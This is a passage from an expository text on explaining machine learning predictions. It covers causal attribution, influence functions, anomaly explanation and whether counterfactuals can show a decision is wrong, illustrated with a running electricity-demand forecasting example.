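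Averages can also hide effects. If a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, flipping either switch always changes the output. But if each switch is on half the time, both have an average effect of zero. Integrated gradients, a popular attribution method, has a related weakness. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) interprets the method's scores as the average effect of small increases in an input along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input, multiplied by the distance between them. As the temperature rises from 4 to 40 °C, the forecast loses 4.4 GW of heating and gains 10.8 GW of cooling, and the score of 6.4 GW doesn't show that the forecast fell before it rose.

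If someone knows how the inputs affect one another, they can also separate an input's direct effect from its indirect effect. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) defines the direct effect as the change in the prediction when the input moves but the features it influences stay at their baseline values. The indirect effect is the change when the input stays at its baseline but those features change as if it had moved. For the change from 4 to 9 °C, the direct effect on the forecast is −2.0 GW and the indirect effect, through today's demand, is −1.25 GW. These add up to the full drop from 29.4 to 26.15 GW.

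People often want to know how a network's output is affected by a concept that no single input represents, such as a tumor in a scan or a cold spell in a week of weather. Measuring this effect requires changing the concept, letting the input change as it would in the world, and comparing the outputs. A cold spell, for instance, lowers the temperature readings and raises the demand readings. The measurement therefore depends on a causal model of how the concept shapes the input, even though the question is about the network. A generator that draws a tumor whenever it adds a scanner mark can't serve as this causal model, because it confuses the effects of the two. Karimi and colleagues meet the same difficulty in recourse, where finding a better job changes both an applicant's income and the length of their employment.

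### Actual causes of a single classification

Average effects describe a model's general behavior, while Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation deals with what caused one particular outcome. In the version that *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) adopts, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. First, the facts and the outcome both occurred. Second, changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. Third, no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions. If no other variables need to be held fixed, the facts are a "but-for" cause, as *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) notes.

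Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat" if it detects ears or a tail, and the photograph shows both. Covering only one of them doesn't change the label, so neither is a cause alone, but the two together are. A companion measure, the degree of responsibility, gives each feature one half, because one other feature must be covered before covering it changes the label.

To apply this to a network, *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) treats each pixel as a variable that is either visible or masked, and the outcome as whether the label stays the same. Masking one pixel never masks another, so the causal graph has only two levels and nobody has to discover it. For the same reason, holding other pixels at their actual values makes no difference, and every actual cause is a but-for cause.

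An explanation in this framework is a smallest set of pixels that is enough to produce the label when the program masks all the others. The cat photograph has two explanations, the ears and the tail. This is nearly the opposite of a counterfactual explanation, because it identifies what preserves the label. Halpern and Pearl's definition covers a set of possible situations, but *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) considers only one situation, because the broader definition gives less intuitive results for images.

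Checking every set of pixels would take far too long. In *Causes and Explanations in Practical Applications*, Hana Chockler describes ranking the pixels as causes first, then building a small sufficient set from the top of the ranking. In one of her examples, a network labels a photograph "cowboy hat". The explanation highlights the part of the picture that produced the label and exposes a mistake, even though the label seems right. The method relies on the network's outputs for heavily masked images, which may be absent from its training data.

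The theory is less helpful for the January alarm. With T = 40 and D = 30, a lower temperature reading would have kept the alarm off, and so would a demand of 24 GW. Both readings are therefore but-for causes, and the definition does not distinguish the faulty reading from the ordinary one.

### Interventions inside the network

A program can also intervene on a network's intermediate values. The demand formula has two internal units, one for heating and one for cooling. At T = 40, the heating unit outputs 0 and the cooling unit outputs 10.8. Copying the cooling unit's value from the run at 4 °C, which is 0, into the run at 40 °C lowers the forecast from 35.8 to 25.0 GW, so the excess comes from the cooling unit. Copying the heating unit's 4.4 as well gives the correct forecast of 29.4 GW.

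Merely reading the units would be weaker evidence. Researchers often train a small model, called a probe, to recover some quantity from a network's activations (its internal values). A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* therefore says that probing lacks the clear causal interpretation that integrated gradients has.

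Internal interventions, like changes to the input, can create unrealistic cases. Copying only the heating value into the run at 40 °C turns on the heating and cooling units together and gives 40.2 GW, but no temperature turns on both. In a deep network with many units, it is much harder to tell which combinations could occur. Researchers who perturb the starting state of a deep-learning weather model similarly have to judge whether the atmosphere could be in the perturbed state.

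### Whether a model has causes at all

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman objects to calling any of these explanations of models causal. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (2026), he argues that a trained model is an abstract object, a function that many computers can carry out. Electrical charges in a chip cause other charges, but the number 9 doesn't cause the number 27.4 any more than 2 and 2 cause 4. Some explanations of models involve no process at all. For example, a theorem shows that a classifier can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once only in special cases, which explains why engineers keep having to trade them off against each other.

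The usual reply uses the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, on which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. People can intervene on a program's inputs, and the output does change. Janzing and colleagues need nothing more to treat inputs as causes. Buijsman accepts most of this. He finds that changing an input meets all of Woodward's conditions for an intervention if one replaces "causes" with "determines". He therefore keeps the methods, including structural causal models, but reinterprets their results as patterns of counterfactual dependence.

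This doesn't explain why explanation runs in only one direction. We explain a forecast by the temperature, not the reverse, but an equation can be solved either way. Some philosophers answer that only one direction gives a definite result. With D at 30, a forecast of 33 GW fits both 35.3 °C and −5 °C, so the forecast doesn't determine what the temperature would have been. Buijsman points out that counterfactual search undermines this answer, because it picks out a single input for a desired output once someone has specified a distance measure. He instead explains the direction by the order of execution. Any computer that runs the model must read the input before it can produce the output, and altering the output afterwards doesn't change the input.

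When a program works as intended, the dispute doesn't change any numbers, but it does affect what an explanation covers. The forecast at 9 °C with D = 30 is 27.4 GW on either view. However, Buijsman's equivalence between the abstract model and the running program holds only if the code has no bugs and the hardware doesn't fail. If a memory error had turned 4.0 into 40, an explanation of the mathematical function would have missed the error, and only an account of the physical machine could have included it.

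## Telling a representative pattern from an anomalous input

A reading of 40 gives the same January forecast of 35.8 GW whether it came from a lost decimal point, a memory error or a real heat wave. An engineer who calls the reading an "outlier" hasn't said whether it is wrong, or why.

### Five reasons to doubt a prediction

People use "anomalous" for several different problems. A corrupted value, such as 40 entered for 4.0 on an ordinary day, should be corrected. A mean of −12 °C during a severe cold spell is rare but accurate, and "correcting" it would spoil the forecast on a day when the grid operator badly needs it.

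A range of weather can be missing from the training data even if it is common where the formula is used. If the records contain no day below −5 °C, the formula extends its heating slope to colder days, even in a country where such days are common. Researchers can also create a gap on purpose, such as by withholding strong storms from a weather model's training data.

Even an accurate and ordinary input can lead to a doubtful prediction. The prediction may depend on a few odd training examples. If the records contain only three very hot days and a broken meter exaggerated demand on one of them, every later forecast for a hot day will include part of that error. Or the model may use a common but spurious pattern, such as the word "Posting" in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup messages. Such a pattern fails for new cases from other sources, but a search for unusual inputs won't find it because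 many training examples share it.

### How familiar an input is to the model

Pizzochero and Ratti borrow a distinction from the philosophy of science, where a theory accommodates a fact if its author built it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact otherwise. They argue that training similarly selects a model to fit data, but to fit its patterns rather than individual inputs. A pattern, for them, is any regularity that allows a shorter description of the data than listing every value. A correct output for a new input is therefore still largely an accommodation if the input shares its patterns with the training data. If it shared none, a correct output would be luck. On this view, the more of an input's patterns the model was selected to fit, the better supported its output is.

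They tested the idea on the lymph-node network, which had learned from tissue patches from one Dutch hospital. They measured how often it ranked a random cancerous patch above a random healthy one. It did so 98% of the time on new slides from the same hospital and 94% of the time on 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently. The network had apparently learned some patterns that appear in slides from both hospitals.

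Nobody can list a network's patterns directly, so Pizzochero and Ratti use distance as a substitute:

1. Run every training patch through the network and record the 512 numbers that come out of its last pooling layer, which are the network's own summary of the patch. Rescale each summary to length 1.
2. Do the same for the new patch.
3. Find the k training patches with the nearest summaries and average their distances.
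4. Divide by √2, the largest distance possible between two such summaries, because none of the numbers is negative.

The result, called the prediction score, lies between 0 and 1. With k = 1, it shows whether the patch closely resembles at least one training example. With k = 1,000, it shows whether the patch lies in a well-populated region. The larger k suits their argument better because a pattern is shared by many examples.

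With k = 10, the median score on the second hospital's patches was 0.11 for correct outputs and 0.19 for wrong ones, so wrong answers are more common far from the training data. But the score is a weak filter for errors, because nine in ten correct outputs scored below 0.21 and so did more than half of the wrong ones. Among correct outputs, the network's confidence fell as the score rose, with a rank correlation of −0.85 (at k = 100).

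Pizzochero and Ratti also examined ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million parameters. They gave it 300 proteins added to a database in 2026, about five years after the model's training data ended, and hid 15% of each sequence. The median score for correctly filled gaps was 0.17 (at k = 10), so even cases that are new to a database can resemble a model's training data. The score is an upper bound because they compared the proteins with a sample of 10,000 older sequences instead of the full training set.

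The score depends on what the network's summary retains. For correct outputs, the median was almost the same at both hospitals (0.18 and 0.19 at k = 1,000), despite the different staining. Pizzochero and Ratti take this as further evidence of accommodation, but it also means that the score would have given little sign that the slides came from another hospital.

The demand formula has a similar limitation because it doesn't include the month. Its records contain a July day with T = 40 and D = 36, only 1.5 standard deviations from the January input. If no January day in the records was warmer than 12 °C, and the engineer compares the input with January days only, the nearest one is at least 3.5 standard deviations away.

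A network can also rely on spurious patterns in familiar inputs. If it relied on the first hospital's staining, that hospital's patches would be entirely familiar and it would do well on them. This is why Pizzochero and Ratti put more weight on success at the second hospital.

### How far the January counterfactual has to move

The nearest counterfactual, 35.3 °C, is as odd for January as the reading of 40 °C, and adding a plausibility limit requires a much larger change. If the limit is 12 °C, the warmest January temperature in the records, the change is 28 degrees, or 3.5 standard deviations instead of 0.58.

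The cold spell with D = 38 and T = −2 also had a forecast of 35.8 GW. Raising its temperature to 5 °C, a change of 0.88 standard deviations, is enough to lower the forecast to 33 GW. The 12 °C limit does not affect this change, because 5 °C is normal for January. The anomaly can be identified because requiring a plausible temperature makes the change six times as long for the faulty input but does not lengthen it for the cold spell.

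Anyone who knows the limit could compare it with the reading directly, so the length adds little here. The length would be more informative for a model with thousands of inputs, where every reading may be normal and only the combination odd, but then someone would need a model of which combinations are plausible.

The same two readings from a real 40 °C day would give the same nearest counterfactual. In July it would be plausible, and in January the constrained change would again be 3.5 standard deviations. The length of the change can show that an input is unlike the records, but no number of queries to the model can show whether the thermometer was wrong or the day was unusually hot. (Researchers have proved related limits for people who contest a model's decision.) The engineer needs other evidence, such as a second thermometer or the next day's demand.

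### Counterfactuals that lower the model's uncertainty

Some models output an estimate of the uncertainty in their predictions. A Bayesian neural network keeps a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. Where the training data do not fully determine the weights, different plausible weights give different predictions, which produces epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, as when two classes overlap.

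Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, look for the smallest change to an input that would make such a network certain. They argue that explaining an uncertain prediction directly is unwise, because the prediction may depend on accidents such as the random weights at the start of training. It is better to explain the uncertainty. Their method, CLUE, minimizes

H(y | G(z)) + d(G(z), x₀)

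where x₀ is the original input and, as in REVISE, z is a code and G is the decoder of a variational autoencoder. H is the network's uncertainty about the decoded input, such as the standard deviation of a numerical forecast, and d is a weighted sum of the absolute changes. REVISE aims for a particular output, while CLUE accepts any output about which the network is confident.

The program encodes the input, decodes it, runs the network to get the uncertainty, and changes the code slightly to reduce that uncertainty. It repeats this at most 35 times. For tabular data, it then highlights the continuous features that moved by at least 15 percentile points and every categorical feature that changed. In one example, the program tidied the lower half of an unclear handwritten digit, whereas simply following the gradient of the uncertainty added what looked like noise.

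Antorán and colleagues tested whether these explanations help people. They showed machine learning students a case the network was uncertain about next to a similar case it was certain about, then asked whether the network would be certain about a third. The cases concerned law students' grades and criminal reoffending. Ten students who saw comparison cases made by CLUE answered 82% of the questions correctly. Other groups of ten scored 62% with cases chosen by a person, 62% with random cases and 53% with cases made by following the gradient.

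The autoencoder can distort the result. When Antorán and colleagues used one with little capacity, encoding and decoding a digit was alone enough to make the network much more certain. CLUE then highlighted details that the autoencoder couldn't reproduce, whether or not they had caused the uncertainty. A single explanation may also be incomplete, so *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) generates a set of them within a fixed distance of the original input's code.

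CLUE is most useful for finding regions without training data, where epistemic uncertainty is high. It would probably miss the January error, because a Bayesian version of the demand formula would have learned about heat from ten summers and might be quite sure of its forecast at 40 °C. Antorán and colleagues ran CLUE only on roughly the most uncertain fifth of their test cases. This selection would exclude confident mistakes and include inputs where two common classes overlap, even though those inputs may be normal.

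### Explaining an alarm from an anomaly detector

The operator could also run a separate anomaly detector on the temperature log. Sulem, Donini and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, explain alarms from deep networks that give the latest few readings an anomaly score. Their search changes those readings, leaves the earlier ones alone, and minimizes

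max(0, score − c) + closeness penalty + roughness penalty

The first term is zero once the score falls to a chosen level c. The roughness penalty adds up the jumps between successive readings, on the assumption that normal series are fairly smooth. The program keeps acceptable versions it finds during the search and shows up to 100 of them, so the user can see how much change the detector allows.

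A variant doesn't use the suspicious readings. It trains a forecasting model, samples many possible continuations of the earlier readings, and keeps those that don't set off the detector. Sulem and colleagues compared this with two versions of the gradient search on 367 real and synthetic series published by Yahoo. With one of their two detectors, the sampled continuations averaged a distance of 0.27 from a typical forecast, compared with 0.78 and 1.23 for the gradient searches. This comparison favors sampling, because the same forecasting model produced both the samples and the typical forecast. The sampled continuations were much farther from the original readings, at 6.06 compared with 1.54 and 2.49.

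This distance would be an advantage for the January log. The nearest reading that the detector accepts could be well above any real January temperature, whereas a forecast based on the previous days, which ended at 5 °C, would probably be close to the true 4.0 °C. But if the temperature really had jumped, the forecast would have replaced a true reading with a more ordinary one.

Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Anomaly Detection*, build counterfactuals from real records instead. Their network detects failing bearings from vibration data. When it raises an alarm, the program finds the most similar healthy recording that the network classifies correctly, then copies its signals into the suspicious recording one at a time until the alarm stops. The data had only two signals, horizontal and vertical acceleration, so the result can direct a mechanic to one of them. Copying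 in a healthy signal could stop the alarm whether the bearing or its sensor was failing.

### Correcting the input once the outcome is known

The next day's demand provides evidence that the model didn't have. Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, start from a forecast f(x) that has missed the actual outcome y, and look for the correction δ to the input that would best have avoided the miss. They minimize

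(y − f(x + δ))² / 2σ² + (λ/2) ‖δ‖² + ν ‖δ‖₁

where σ is the typical size of the model's errors near this input. The last two terms penalize the sum of the squared corrections and the sum of the absolute ones, which keeps the corrections small and few. The search needs only the ability to run the model, because it estimates slopes by fitting a straight-line model to nearby samples.

Suppose demand turns out to be 29.4 GW, so the forecast of 35.8 GW was 6.4 GW too high. Lowering the temperature by 10.7 degrees to 29.3 °C, a change of 1.3 standard deviations, would remove the error. Changing D alone would require 3.2 standard deviations. The method therefore attributes the error mainly to the temperature, which is correct. But the formula gives 29.4 GW at both 29.3 °C and the true 4.0 °C, and the method chooses 29.3 °C because the penalty is lower for a smaller change.

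If 40 °C had been real and demand had reached 35.8 GW, the forecast would have been correct. The actual demand can therefore distinguish an input error from a rare event, which the model alone can't do, but it is known too late to prevent a false alarm.

Attribution scores don't use this evidence. At the January input, LIME would give the temperature a slope of about 0.6 GW per degree whether demand was 29.4 or 42 GW. Explaining the error f(x) − y instead of the forecast doesn't help, because subtracting a fixed number leaves the slope unchanged. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) proves that, for a given input, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give the same scores whatever the deviation.

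A large prediction error can also come from a flaw in the model. Idé and colleagues applied their method to an office building in India, where a model predicted electricity use from 12 inputs describing the weather and the time. Around Thursday, October 19, actual use was far from the prediction. The method's corrections involved the time of day and the indicators for Saturday and Sunday, so electricity use looked like that of a weekend. October 19 was a national holiday. The inputs and the building's equipment were probably fine, but the model had no holiday calendar. The building's managers valued the hint, but someone still had to look up the date. Idé and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell without the training data whether an anomaly comes from a poor model or an unusual case.

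### Finding the training examples behind a prediction

Training-data attribution can show whether a prediction leans on a few odd examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a tool from robust statistics that estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining the model. If there are n training examples, removing example i changes the loss (the model's error) on a given case by approximately

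(1/n) gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, which measures how that loss changes with each parameter. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves, and the sharper the curve, the less the parameters move when one example is removed. Multiplying gᵢ by the inverse of H estimates how far the parameters would move without example i. Multiplying the result by g, the gradient of the loss on the case in question, estimates how much the loss on that case would change. A positive value means that removing the example would make the prediction worse. If g is instead the gradient of the prediction itself, the result estimates the change in the prediction.

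Consider only the cooling slope in the demand formula, and suppose that the July day at 40 °C used 1 GW more than the fitted formula gives. That day was 18 degrees above the threshold of 22. If the squares of the degrees above the threshold add up to 5,000 over all the hot days in the records, the influence function estimates that removing this day would lower a forecast at 40 °C by 0.065 GW. Refitting the slope gives 0.069. With so few hot days that the squares add up to only 500, the estimate is 0.65 GW, but refitting gives 1.84. The estimate is therefore worst when the prediction depends heavily on one odd day, which is when the engineer most needs it. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, describe the same weakness when a whole group of examples is removed, and reduce the error by adding a second-order term.

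The theory assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that H has an inverse, and deep networks generally satisfy neither condition. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared estimated influences with the results of removing examples and training further. For the handwritten digit with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 in a small network with 2,600 parameters, 0.51 in one with 44,000, and 0.22 in the much deeper ResNet-50. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also made a difference. In a tiny network that classified irises, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it.

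On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15, but retraining was not a reliable standard there. When Basu and colleagues continued training without removing anything, the loss on one of the two images fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph among 1.2 million. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined these experiments and the procedures researchers use to validate influence functions. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows that a small change to a test image can also alter its influence scores, and that this instability gets worse as the number of inputs grows.

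Newer methods avoid some of these problems. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes how MAGIC, from 2025, fixes the random initial parameters and the order of the data, so that the final model depends only on how much weight each example gets. It then differentiates through every step of training, which gives the exact influence function without inverting H. The scores are valid only if the training recipe makes training smooth enough. MAGIC also doesn't fix the error in the hot-day example, which came from extrapolating an exact derivative to the removal of a whole day.

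*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) instead scores examples by how much uncertainty removing them would cause. The older approximation is still used, for instance in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), because it requires no retraining. If several parties supply the training data, they may have reasons to manipulate the scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) says researchers have rarely considered this risk.

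Influence functions can reveal more than a search for similar examples can. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which uses them to detect anomalies, cites evidence that they reflect shared mechanisms inside a network as well as surface resemblance. In a network trained on two kinds of arithmetic, for example, they captured which examples relied on which internal circuit. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses influence functions to look for spurious patterns, which a person may notice when the most influential examples share an irrelevant trait.

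The high-summer days behind the January forecast would look odd to an engineer because the records include dates, which the formula doesn't use. The same days would look normal behind a forecast for a real heat wave in July.

### A forecasting system that flags its own anomalies

*Explaining bad forecasts in global time series models* (Rožanec, Trajkova and colleagues, 2021) combined several of these ideas in one system. Its forecasting model used gradient-boosted decision trees, not a deep network. Each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. The model was "global", meaning it learned from many time series at once. The data were 2,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition and 2,000 series of daily visits to Wikipedia articles. The model forecast one step ahead from 33 features, such as the average and the number of peaks in the last few values.

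The system processes each forecast as follows:

1. Add the forecast to the end of its series and run three anomaly detectors. Flag the forecast if all three consider it anomalous.
2. Use LIME to find the five features that mattered most to a flagged forecast.
3. Search the training data for up to ten cases in which those features are almost identical.
4. Draw thousands of random values for the important features, set the others to their averages, and keep the combinations for which the forecast is no longer anomalous.

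A dashboard shows counterfactuals and similar training cases. The counterfactuals need not be close to the original input, so they are better at showing what a normal case looks like than what would have to change in this one. The training cases' similarity to the input doesn't prove that they influenced the forecast. Rožanec and colleagues suggest using influence functions in future to find the cases that did.

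The system flagged 1,857 of the 24,000 forecasts on the M4 data as anomalous. The detectors also found the actual outcome anomalous for 1,553 of these (84%), compared with 18% of all outcomes. On the Wikipedia data, they did so for 991 of the 1,398 flagged forecasts (71%). Most flagged forecasts therefore correctly predicted an anomaly, although they weren't necessarily close to the actual outcome.

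Rožanec and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed when they replaced each flagged forecast with a naive one that repeats the last observed value. The model's average scaled error rose from 0.739 to 0.764 on the M4 data and from 0.683 to 0.722 on the Wikipedia data. Because only the flagged forecasts changed, the original forecasts must on average have been more accurate than their naive replacements. Rožanec and colleagues attribute the increase in error to too many false alarms from the detectors. But most of the flags matched unusual outcomes, so the larger mistake was treating anomalous forecasts as wrong.

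Rožanec and colleagues also retrained the model without the training cases that resembled the flagged ones. On the M4 data, removing the cases similar to any flagged forecast (2.8% of the training data) left the error at 0.739. Removing them only where the naive forecast was also anomalous lowered it to 0.736. On the Wikipedia data, the error stayed at 0.683 either way. They conclude that removing particular cases can improve a model, but the gain here was tiny. An anomalous forecast is often right, and the model may have learned to predict unusual months from some of the odd training cases that resemble it.

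## Whether a counterfactual can show that a prediction is wrong

An odd forecast may still be right, so an engineer needs more reason than its oddness to reject it. An explanation that conflicts with common sense might provide that reason. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, trace this hope to Selbst and Barocas, who argued in 2018 that people can challenge a decision by comparing its explanation with their own intuitions.

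Their example uses 1,000 German credit records and a decision tree that they deliberately allowed to overfit. They searched for the rejected applicant with the closest counterfactual and found one who had asked for a loan of 1,344. The tree would have approved the loan if the applicant had asked for 1,382. A lender shouldn't become more willing to lend when the same person asks for more money, so something is wrong with the model, but the rejection may still have been correct.

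### What counts as a wrong decision

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Let y be 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who wouldn't. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively correct if it matches y.

The bank can't know the outcome y in advance, so it has to accept some risk. It lends if p(x), the probability of repayment given the applicant's features x, is above a threshold τ. The resulting decision, d(x), is epistemically correct, but it can still turn out badly, for example if a reliable applicant loses her job and defaults.

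The bank doesn't know p either. It has a model's estimate p̂ and the recorded features x̃, which may differ from the true ones. Its actual decision, d̂(x̃), is to lend if p̂(x̃) is above τ. The applicant has epistemic grounds to contest the decision if d̂(x̃) differs from d(x), and normative grounds if it differs from y. Both standards come from the bank's own aims and tolerance for risk, so a bank that takes them seriously should reverse a decision that fails them.

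The January alarm fails both, since neither the true readings nor the actual demand called for one.

### An error somewhere nearby

A common intuition is that very similar people should get the same decision. A counterfactual search is a good way to look for violations of this rule, because it finds a similar input with a different decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a person and her counterfactual should get the same decision, and are less than ε apart, then the model makes a wrong decision somewhere within ε of her.

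The correct decision is the same for both inputs, but the model's decisions differ, so one of them must be wrong, though this proof does not establish which.

In the counterexample, each person has a single feature x between 0 and 1, which we can think of as a credit score. The probability of repayment equals x and the threshold is 0.5, so the bank should accept people who score above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x for scores below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest, so it accepts people who score between 0.25 and 0.75.

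Someone with a score of 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is rejected. At 0.26, the estimate would be 0.52 and they would be accepted. The two scores are close and both deserve rejection, so the intuition applies and the model has made an error. But the error is the acceptance at 0.26, and the person who complained was correctly rejected.

Someone with a score of 0.8 also gets an estimate of 0.4 and is rejected, with a counterfactual 0.06 away, at 0.74. This time the rejection is the error, but the rule about similar people can't distinguish between the two complaints.

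The rule also has exceptions. A bank may lend to an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. Any threshold will put some nearly identical cases on opposite sides, even if the model is perfect, and a counterfactual search is designed to find such cases. So the fact that the grid operator's alarm is on at 33.1 GW and off at 32.9 GW is not evidence against the forecast.

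### The same gap in LIME and Anchors

People also expect some features to push a decision in one direction, such as a higher income making a loan more likely. LIME's coefficients can reveal a push in the wrong direction. Suppose that p really does rise with a feature but LIME gives it a negative coefficient w. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the model's probabilities must be wrong somewhere nearby if

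mean squared error of LIME's fit < variance of w × (the feature)

provided that LIME samples the features independently and stays within ε. If the model were accurate throughout this region, its output would rise with the feature. A falling line can't fit a rising curve any better than it fits a flat one, and its error against a flat one is at least the variance on the right. A smaller error therefore means that the model isn't rising as it should.

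This result is weaker than the one for counterfactuals, because a wrong probability needn't produce a wrong decision. In the credit example, the model gives someone with a score of 0.6 a probability of 0.8, and LIME finds a slope of −2. The slope should be positive, and at a score of 0.55 the model gives a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.55. Yet the model correctly accepts everyone whose score is within 0.1 of this person's.

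LIME's positive slope for temperature in the January forecast is also counterintuitive, because an engineer expects warmth to reduce demand in winter. The formula isn't wrong, and the surprise is useful only because it might lead the engineer to check the reading.

The third intuition is that certain facts are reason enough for a decision. A method called Anchors finds conditions under which the model's decision almost always stays the same. In the credit data, it found that a decision tree rejected everyone with a low checking-account status and a loan longer than 31.5 months. An expert might hold that good savings are reason enough to approve a long loan. Ten training cases met both the tree's conditions and the expert's, so the two conflict on those cases. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the overlap between two such sets of conditions is large enough, at least one decision nearby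 is wrong.

They are wrong to say that this result, too, falls short of the case at hand. The theorem requires a reason that applies to the person, but their counterexample is a person with a score of 0.55, and the reason they use covers only scores below 0.5. If a reason really is sufficient and covers the person, it determines the correct decision without the anchor, and a contrary decision is wrong. In practice, it is hard to find reasons that hold without exception, since heavy debts can outweigh a high salary or good savings.

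### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues then turn to evidence that they think can justify a reversal. The first kind is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally accurate models give different predictions for the same case. Training involves many choices that the data don't settle, including arbitrary ones such as the random numbers that set the initial weights. Other choices would have produced another model with an equal claim to be right. (Its counterfactuals might differ too.)

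Suppose a lender trains 20 models in the same way, changing only such choices, and all of them meet its standard of accuracy. For one applicant, 14 models reject and 6 accept. If the correct decision is to accept, 14 of the 20 are wrong. If it is to reject, 6 are wrong. Either way, at least 6/20 = 0.3 of the models are wrong about this applicant. In general,

P(the decision is wrong) ≥ min{P(accept), P(reject)}

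where the probabilities are over the models that the training process could have produced.

The bound assumes that the applicant's features are recorded correctly. It also assumes that the model in use is a random draw from the same process as the comparison models, and that the lender has no good reason to think it is better. The lender must choose the comparison models without looking at the applicant, or it could pick ones that agree.

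Twenty models give only a rough estimate. Six acceptances out of 20 are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.54. The estimate of the bound is also too low on average. If the training process produced models that split evenly between acceptance and rejection, the bound would be 0.5, but estimates from sets of 20 models would average 0.41.

The 0.3 is the minimum chance of error for a model drawn at random, before anyone knows what that model decides, and not the chance that this particular rejection is wrong. It would be the same for an applicant with 6 rejections and 14 acceptances. The bound can show that a decision depended heavily on luck, which seems a good reason to have a person look at the case, but it can't show that the decision is more likely wrong than right, because it never exceeds 0.5.

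Agreement among refitted models proves even less. If the engineer refitted the demand formula 20 times, every version would probably raise the alarm at a reading of 40, so the estimated bound would be zero, even though the assumption about correct features fails here.

### Wrong values and missing facts

Incorrect features are the second kind of evidence. A lender's file might include an old job, a duplicated debt or a court judgment against someone with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues propose what-if access, which would let people run the model on a limited number of inputs they choose. If someone proves that her recorded features are wrong, and the model decides differently when she enters the true ones, the original decision was epistemically wrong.

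This assumes that the model's decisions are correct when its inputs are correct. A lender that relies on the model can hardly deny this, but an applicant who has just argued that the model was selected by chance from many possible models will find it awkward to assume.

For the January alarm, a single query at 4.0 °C would show that the alarm stays off at that temperature, but the engineer would still need separate proof that 4.0 °C was the true temperature.

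The third kind is evidence about a factor the model doesn't use. If a detector flags a student's essay as cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The accusation may have been reasonable given the essay alone, but it isn't once the professor has seen the drafts. Such evidence comes closest to showing that a decision is normatively wrong, but it doesn't always exist. For example, nothing could have persuaded a bank to lend to a high-risk applicant who would later win the lottery and repay the loan.

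Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that ideal predictions based on more features never lead to more normatively wrong decisions on average. As stated, it holds only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, and everyone in some group has a 91% chance. The lender accepts them all and is wrong about 9%. New evidence divides the group into halves with chances of 97% and 85%. The lender now rejects the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and is wrong about 44% of the group. The evidence leads to more mistakes but still helps the lender, because a threshold of 90% implies that a default is nine times as bad as a missed customer.

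### Checking the record and asking one's own questions

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what information different people would need. In their example, a bank's system rejects Aisha's mortgage application because her recorded debt-to-income ratio is too high. The record is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error or outdated figures.

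Suppose the bank's limit is 40% and Aisha's true ratio is 35%. If the explanation is "had your ratio been below 40%, you would have been approved", she will see the mistake at once. But many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and she might instead learn that she would have been approved for a smaller mortgage, which wouldn't help her find the mistake in her record. In the January case, the search happened to pick the right feature, temperature, so an engineer who knew it was near freezing would notice that the true temperature was already well below 35.3 °C.

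Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should show Aisha her record, ask her to confirm it, and rerun the application if anything is wrong. This checks every entry, while a counterfactual usually mentions only one or two. They say that it guarantees finding any error, which is too optimistic, because people overlook mistakes even in forms they filled in themselves. It also requires someone who knows the true values, as Aisha knows her debts, and there is no such person for data such as temperature readings.

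Their second case involves an accurate record of an unusual patient. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, who is vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and that the risk would not be high if he ate meat. The general pattern is sound, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause anemia. But Yaojun has thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. If he knows enough medicine, the explanation gives him a reason to think he is one of the few patients the model gets wrong.

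Even then, he has refuted only the reason for the prediction. His risk may still be high, because thalassemia can itself cause anemia and fatigue.

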